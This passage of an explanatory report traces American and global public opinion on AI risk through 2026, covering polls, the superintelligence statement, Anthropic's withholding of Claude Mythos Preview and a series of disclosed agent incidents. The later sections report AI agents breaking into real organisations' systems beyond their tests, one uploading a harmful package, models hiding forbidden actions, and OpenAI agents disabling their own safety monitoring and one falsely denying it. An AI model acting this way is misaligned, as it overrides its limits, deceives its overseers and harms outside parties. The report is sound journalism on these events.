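The experiment's design also made a good impression of ChatGPT more likely. Participants used it for ordinary office work, most found it useful, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. A person who talked with a chatbot for two hours about its hidden wishes, as Roose did, might have answered differently. The experiment also could not show what people would think after months of use, or once AI became good enough to replace them. According to the University of St.Gallen, Haslberger and his colleagues expect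 that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with more mixed results. In April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot, some of the 220 participants talked briefly with one based on GPT-3.5. They became less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not of more abstract or speculative uses of AI. Their hopes for AI stayed the same.

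That seems to conflict with the British finding about threats to humanity, but the smaller study could easily have missed such an effect. With about 110 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of more than a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary. A change from 50% to 42% agreement is less than half that size. Schmidt and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, because a pleasant conversation is good evidence about the chatbot someone has just used but much weaker evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

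Neither experiment provides evidence that ordinary chatbot use frightens people. If the British result applied to every new user and lasted, the growth in use since 2023 would have lowered the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to humanity by only about two percentage points. So chatbots may have slightly reassured the people who used them while news about AI kept national concern steady.

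### The second wave of warnings

People who feared advanced AI tried again to reach the general public in late 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares, who had both warned about it for years, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The title summarises their argument, which leaves little room for Altman's hope that society can learn from a series of weaker systems.

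On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released an open letter demanding that developers stop trying to build such systems (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the idea. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the prohibition had no end date, but it left companies free to build AI for particular purposes such as medicine.

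Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again, and people from outside computing joined them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter about AI safety and counted more than 50,000 signatures that autumn. The total, which includes 5,000 from a separate petition, later passed 71,000, more than twice as many as the pause letter received.

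The statement made public opinion one of its two conditions, and the institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the other 95% included everyone who was unsure, and people who wanted tighter rules but no ban. The figure of 64% is closer to what the statement asked for.

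Even the 64% figure only measures support for a policy after a pollster has raised the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published the following month, points out that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low among the issues that matter to them. It argues that politicians and organised interests largely decide what happens in such cases. The book and the statement may have made superintelligence better known without making it a priority for voters.

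It's hard to find an effect on general concern. Pew's figure barely moved between June 2025, before the book and the statement, and June 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory found more Americans naming AI unprompted after the campaign than before it, but those surveys were twenty months apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

### A talk at Harvard

One small study measured how the book's argument affected an audience. Soares spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

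*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording came from the AI Impacts survey of researchers, with an added instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

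These people were already very worried before the event, with an average estimate of 50.5%, compared with about 16% among AI researchers in 2023. Their average rose to 56.9% afterwards. The median moved much further, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, because people chose from seven ranges and a fairly small shift was enough to push the median into the next one. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

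| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, perhaps because the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to support an explanation, though they may have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive than the rest of the audience did. Participants also rated their earlier knowledge after the event, when some newcomers may have realised how little they had known.

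Among newcomers, an hour of argument had the opposite effect to half an hour of office work with ChatGPT in the British experiment. The Harvard evidence is considerably weaker. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody asked them again weeks later, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study.

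The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* usually already have some interest in the possibility, and the study doesn't show how the talk would affect people who would never have come.

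## A publicly withheld model and incidents with AI agents in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The public could only read about what Mythos could do, whereas people had learned what ChatGPT could do by trying it. That summer, people also read that AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, had broken into real organisations' computers during developers' tests. Any worry these reports caused about advanced AI didn't come from using the systems.

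### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding mistakes in software and working out how an attacker could use them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that these abilities came from general improvements rather than special training in hacking, so other developers could expect the same from their own models.

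Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

The refusal to release applied only to Mythos Preview. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it eventually wanted people to use "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

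Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was concerned that people would use the model to attack computers, a narrower concern than losing control of AI. In the technical document that accompanied the announcement, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from misalignment was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also said that its policy on catastrophic risks hadn't required it to withhold the model.

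But the document also contained a broader warning. Anthropic had seen its models take forbidden actions in rare cases and, in even rarer ones, apparently try to hide them. The company called it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. A reader who heard only that a company had built something too dangerous to release could easily have mistaken the two warnings for one.

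### Bankers, ministers and legislators

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at short notice to make sure they were preparing for attacks by models like Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday.

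The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. They had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reported that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wanted to raise it with his counterparts.

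Many of these officials hadn't been able to test the model. European regulators complained that they lacked information about it, and an executive at a large European bank told the Financial Times that the matter was serious if Anthropic's description was true, but it was too early to know. American banks with access were less pessimistic. Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, said "AI is our friend" and looked forward to using Mythos to improve the bank's systems.

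Legislators' worries were more mixed. At a House of Representatives roundtable on 16 April, members discussed the possible destruction of humanity, civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness (Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a person who attended as saying that members of both parties concentrated on preserving America's lead in AI. They also asked which government agencies were using the model.

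Because of Mythos, President Trump's administration also hurried to set a policy on new models. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but technology companies and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, objected. The final order made participation voluntary and ruled out a licensing system (Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026)). On 1 June, the European Commission confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land.

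Governments reacted to Mythos within days, far faster than they had to ChatGPT. But they treated Mythos mainly as a computer security problem, and most of the officials involved wanted access to it.

### Two models held back, four years apart

Anthropic had also kept the first Claude private for several months in 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field knew there was a model to release. Google's LaMDA had started out private too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely. That is technically wrong, but it shows how easily even people who follow AI closely can overlook a decision to withhold a model when it gets little publicity.

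At the end of April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed six striking facts about AI, including the existence of a model "so powerful that its maker won't release it to the public".

Anthropic had grown from a small start-up in 2022 to a company that investors valued at $965 billion by May 2026. In 2022 it worried that a release might start a race, which is hard to put in a headline, while in 2026 it could name particular flaws in particular programs. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts these flaws with the vaguer fears about GPT-2. Britain also now had a government institute, a product of the Bletchley summit, that could test Anthropic's claims within days.

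Chatbots probably also contributed to concern in 2026, though less directly than in 2023. Far more people used them by 2026, so a reader could picture Mythos as a much stronger version of something familiar, whereas in 2019 a newspaper had to explain what a language model was before explaining why anyone would withhold one.

Anthropic may not have been able to keep quiet about the model in any case. After a data leak at the company, Fortune had reported in March that the model existed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

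### Responsible disclosure or publicity?

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared it to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to the potential victims it picks as customers. In remarks quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he accepted that some of the safety concerns were real but objected to people who use such concerns to argue that they alone should control AI.

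Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and people had accused him of much the same thing when he asked the Senate for regulation in 2023. His comparison is also wrong about who paid at first, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use. But Anthropic planned to charge afterwards, at two and a half times the price it later set for its strongest public model, and giving the world's largest companies free use is a common way to win customers.

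Other facts fit the publicity interpretation. Finance ministers spent a week discussing Anthropic's product. Less than two months after the announcement, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and about nine days later it released a model of the same class to everyone. A reputation for having the most powerful AI in the world was clearly valuable to a company about to seek investors.

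The best evidence that Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities were more than publicity comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated company network. The institute's researchers estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No model had completed the attack before, and the next best averaged 16 steps.

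The institute's test networks had nobody defending them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the researchers couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The bank executive's doubts could still be right. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a newer version tested a month later finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the second result is harder to attribute to luck.

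The partners' results support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is Anthropic's own figure, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and the other programs it had named fixed the flaws in their software, which they wouldn't have needed to do if the claims were only advertising.

The danger was therefore real, whatever Anthropic's motives. Those are harder to judge, because caution and self-interest were both reasons to make the same announcement. Anthropic warned the people who maintain vulnerable software, as a purely cautious company would have, but it also told everyone else, as a company that wanted attention would have. Withholding the model from the public cost it some sales, which makes its caution more believable, but the attention may have been worth more than the sales.

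It isn't clear that the decision to withhold the model was Anthropic's alone. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the decision as its own and said only that it had been talking with officials.

### The move to wider release

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Fable had the same underlying abilities as a new restricted model, Mythos 5, but its safeguards passed most risky requests about computer security or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable because it had more confidence in these safeguards.

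Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, a change that took nine weeks. The release was consistent with the plan the company published in April, although the plan's phrase "eventual goal" had suggested a longer wait.

The government was less confident, and on 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

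Officials feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei had resisted. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons the same day.

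This episode gives some support to each reading of the April announcement. The government imposed export controls, which governments don't usually do in response to a marketing claim. But if officials were right about the safeguards, Anthropic released Fable too early, just as it was preparing to sell shares. The officials' motives are also open to question, because the Pentagon had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since the start of the year over military uses of its models. Members of Congress responded warily, and some wanted more information before they took a side (CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*).

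The controls didn't last, nor did the original policy of withholding this class of model from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a successor that costs less than Fable 5 and is available to any subscriber. Security professionals can apply for a Mythos version with fewer restrictions.

### How OpenAI's approach differed

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, with selected security companies and researchers. OpenAI had trained this version further for security work and given it fewer restrictions. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld its best general model from everyone outside the project.

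Ordinary users of ChatGPT lost nothing under this arrangement, which fits OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. It also attracted less attention. By early June, British government tests ranked ChatGPT among the strongest systems for several kinds of hacking task, but no central banker had called an emergency meeting about it. The newer version of Mythos had still outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May, so the two companies were not deciding how to release equally capable models.

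The two companies' approaches became more similar over the summer. Anthropic moved to a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for approved users, which is close to what OpenAI had done in April. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners and delayed the public launch. Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". For a few weeks, American officials decided for both companies whether to hold models back, a question developers had argued about for years.

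### Agents in other people's computers

The incidents that followed involved AI agents that the developers themselves were running. The table lists the main disclosures.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI | Models escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests |
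| August | Meta | A model had broken into another company's systems during a test |
| By 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident of the same kind |
| September | Google | Gemini had entered three companies' systems |
| September | OpenAI | An agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June |
| 20 October | OpenAI | Agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring in two cases |

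The reports on Meta and Google come from CNN and The Indian Express, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the Australian case. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Human error and the models' behaviour both contributed to Anthropic's incidents. Its testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library after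 recognising that this would be a real attack if the environment was real.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public. Restricting access to a model can stop strangers from misusing it, but doesn't protect outsiders from mistakes in the developer's own tests. The public debate about Mythos in April had focused on who should be allowed to use it, a question that covers only the first of these risks.

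The October cases look less like accidents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

None of the incidents meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, but they come closer than Sydney did in 2023. The agents entered real systems, in some cases without anyone noticing for months, while Sydney only wrote about hacking.

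### How officials responded

Members of Congress reacted more sharply to the incidents than they had to Mythos. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar called for hearings, federal rules to prevent a repetition and a full investigation of the company's responsibility. Anthropic's reply didn't satisfy the office, which complained in a second letter that the earliest break-in, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office doubted that Anthropic would have found anything without that disclosure.

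That doubt seems reasonable, but the sequence also shows a benefit of disclosure. OpenAI's admission apparently prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then published what it found. Companies that expect only blame for such reports have less reason to look.

In early August, five Democratic senators argued that the administration had been too passive about the Hugging Face break-in and had overstepped when it restricted Fable, according to CyberScoop. They also worried that unpredictable American rules would drive customers to Chinese models. In their letter, released by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), they accepted that the June restrictions might have addressed a real security concern, but objected that officials had negotiated the solution out of public view.

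Australia's government learned in September about a breach in June. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

### A different kind of story from 2023

In February 2023 testers discovered and published Sydney's behaviour, and Microsoft then had to explain it. In 2026 most of the information came from the developers, who chose what to describe and when. Readers had no transcript to judge and could not repeat the tests.

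Reporters also covered different subjects in 2026. They had written in 2023 about what a chatbot had said and whether it meant it, but now wrote about unauthorised access, late notification and who was at fault, as they would for any serious security breach. This made the danger more concrete, but probably less personal for most readers. Roose's readers could imagine a chatbot telling them to leave their spouse, but people find it harder to feel threatened by a package in a software library unless it breaks something they use.

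### Did these events raise concern?

The Mythos announcement doesn't seem to have changed general unease about AI. When Pew questioned Americans on 22–28 June, general concern was almost the same as a year earlier, even though the story had been in the news for eleven weeks and the government had just forced Anthropic to switch Fable off. Pew's broad question could have missed a growing fear of hackers or of losing control of AI, but if the news had alarmed people as much as the events of 2023 did, Pew should have detected it.

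The agent incidents happened after that survey. Their timing fits the latest rise in the share of Americans who name AI unprompted in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. But Mythos, the export controls and several months of rapid progress in AI also came between its two most recent surveys.

People had other reasons to dislike AI in the same months. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes two attacks. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. A few days later, in April, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Candidates in November's congressional elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Young Americans' anger about AI had also risen before Anthropic announced Mythos.

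A dispute over a data centre could easily make someone say that AI does more harm than good, but it is unlikely to make them name AI as a cause of human extinction. The incidents are therefore a more plausible explanation for the Observatory's result than for a rise in general dislike of AI. A stronger test would be to survey the same people about losing control of AI, once in mid-July and again in August, after the first disclosures but before the election campaign peaked.

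## Public opinion in 2026: what people fear

Between 13 and 28 September 2026, four pollsters asked Americans how dangerous AI was and how fast companies should develop it. The subject was unusually prominent that month. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone, a call from Amodei for a slowdown, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence. Most Americans said they were worried, but the share who did depended heavily on the question.

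### Fear for human survival

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 24–27 September, 1,202 adults answered "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Roser (2026) concludes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This conclusion is fair if "a risk" includes a small one. The survey question is about future systems that could potentially be a threat, so someone who puts the danger at 1% can honestly say they are somewhat concerned.

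Politico's poll better shows how large people think the danger is. Public First, a research firm in London, questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* combines all three groups, as Politico did. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%.

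Fear for human survival has probably grown since ChatGPT's first months. In January 2023 Monmouth found that 55% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 25% were very worried. Quinnipiac's figures on a similar question are 18 and 13 points higher. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than seven points. But part of the difference may come from wording and timing, since people may admit to being "concerned" more readily than to being "worried", and Quinnipiac's interviewers called during a wave of alarming news. The Existential Risk Observatory, which didn't change its question, also found a rise.

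Expectations about AI in everyday life followed a different pattern, worsening before March and then holding roughly steady. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the next six months, Anthropic withheld Mythos, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other people's systems, and insiders warned of extinction, yet the figure in September was 53%.

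That rise is hard to see in Pew's series, perhaps because Pew offers a middle answer and Quinnipiac doesn't. Someone with mixed feelings who becomes slightly more negative can change sides in Quinnipiac's poll but still choose the middle answer in Pew's.

Roser compared five random-sample surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. Few people were enthusiastic. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

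### Jobs, privacy and misuse

Fear for jobs is about as common as concern for human survival, and the evidence that fear for jobs has grown is stronger. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a question about the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and Newsmax reports Quinnipiac's March questions about work. The table also includes a Pew result on personal information from ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), a result on privacy from Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026), and one on education from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

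| What people expect or fear | Share | Earlier share | Pollster, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs in the country | 71% | 64% (2024) | Pew, June |
| Fewer job opportunities | 70% | 56% (2025) | Quinnipiac, March |
| Their own job becoming obsolete (workers only) | 30% | 21% (2025) | Quinnipiac, March |
| More harm than good in education | 64% | 54% (2025) | Quinnipiac, March |
| Less secure personal information | 71% | | Pew, February |
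| Harm to privacy (voters only) | 63% | | Fox News, April |
| A threat to human survival | 73% | | Quinnipiac, September |

These figures don't show which fear is strongest, because someone can expect AI to reduce jobs without worrying about it. Many more people expect AI to reduce jobs in general than worry about their own, so much of this fear is for other people or for the country.

When Quinnipiac asked people in September to choose which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to do harm.

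At least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so the 73% does not measure how many people mainly fear losing control of AI. Many of those adults may have been thinking of terrorists or governments armed with AI.

When political pollsters test messages about AI, those about more familiar dangers cause the most concern. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a July survey in closely contested congressional districts, where the most concerning messages were about harm to children and rising prices. About two thirds of Democrats are now very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams.

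Many people use AI despite being concerned about it. In a December 2025 survey by Navigator Research, 77% of Americans used AI and 70% were concerned about its growing use, so both were true of at least 47%.

### How 73% and 34% can both be right

In the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, 34% of respondents named AI, unprompted, as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. This result is compatible with Quinnipiac's higher figure of 73%.

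A woman might think nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction, followed by a pandemic, climate change and then AI. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned about AI, but wouldn't mention it if the Observatory asked her for three causes of extinction. Assuming that everyone who names AI is also concerned about it, and that the two samples are comparable, about 39% of people would be concerned about AI but not name it. Some of them would have ranked AI fourth, and others wouldn't have thought of it until an interviewer brought it up.

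Polls that asked three different questions got similar figures for more serious worry. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% saw at least a significant risk, and in the Observatory's 34% named AI. The similarity may be partly coincidence, especially since the Observatory's online sample was small. Roser excluded polls whose participants sign themselves up, because their results can be badly wrong. In his example, one such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. Still, about a third is a more sensible estimate than three quarters for the share of Americans who take the danger seriously without much prompting.

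### Why some countries are more nervous

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Its article *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) places the United States among the more nervous countries, alongside Britain, Canada and Australia. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

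*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries that asked more directly about use. In the median country, 81% of people knew about AI tools and 43% used them daily. People who used AI more often generally trusted its answers more and felt better about it, and countries with more use tended to have more positive feelings too. The United States was an exception. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones there, as they did in only two other countries, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

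Levels of use therefore don't explain the differences between countries. Similar products reached much of the world at about the same time, yet people are enthusiastic in some places and uneasy in others. This makes it unlikely that chatbots have the same large effect on everyone who tries them, though it doesn't prove that use is reassuring, as Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell acknowledges.

Diego-Rosell called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon". That seems too strong given the results from Egypt and Palestine, and he hadn't yet seen results from Germany or France. He also suggested that people who are already anxious may answer questions about AI more anxiously. War could explain some of the Palestinian answers, but those from the Netherlands and New Zealand would need a different explanation.

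Distrust of government may help explain American pessimism about AI. Ipsos attributes the pessimism to widespread distrust and to the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Changes in opinion after a Republican president replaced a Democratic one also support the idea that politics matters. ABC News reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. By June 2026, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to feel more concerned than excited about AI (56% to 49%).

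But trust in the government can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans became more confident in the government and about half of them were still mainly concerned. Americans also distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. In May, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought the companies were encouraging AI use to gain power and to replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science or make people's tasks easier.

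The economic outlook probably matters too, because people who expect the gains from AI to go to somebody else have little reason to be excited about it. But people don't seem to be judging mainly by their own prospects. Ipsos found that American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally, though they had also seen less benefit from it. In the United States, 49% of workers said AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

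News coverage could explain why English-speaking countries stand out. Of the seven Western countries that Gallup found especially negative or worried, all but the Netherlands have English as a main or official language, so their people can easily follow American news about AI. Gault points out that Americans had heard repeated warnings in recent months that AI could end all life. Those warnings can't have created the pattern, because Ipsos had already found it in 2025. Earlier warnings may have contributed, but English-speaking countries have a lot else in common, including wealth. Results from Germany and France, which are rich but less exposed to English-language news, would help separate the effect of news from that of wealth.

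### Slow down, pause or stop?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

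The incidents and warnings of the summer probably don't explain this result, since 63% of Americans had already told Pew in February, before Mythos, that AI was advancing too quickly. Many more people gave no view on the pace in Pew's poll than in the AP-NORC poll. Among those with a view, about 75% chose "too quickly" in February, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The questions differ, so this isn't evidence that people became less concerned over the summer, but there's no sign that they wanted a slowdown more.

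Support for halting development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, reported that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and the rest didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

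Many people who say yes to a pause therefore seem to want something milder, and accept a pause when the milder option isn't offered. Campaigners for a pause and their opponents can both cite polls truthfully, because most Americans say they support a pause but most also say they don't want to stop.

Opinion on regulation is much less sensitive to wording. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

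Some people support regulating AI without being frightened of it. At least 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents must have supported safety standards without being concerned about human survival. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country thought the government had regulated it too little.

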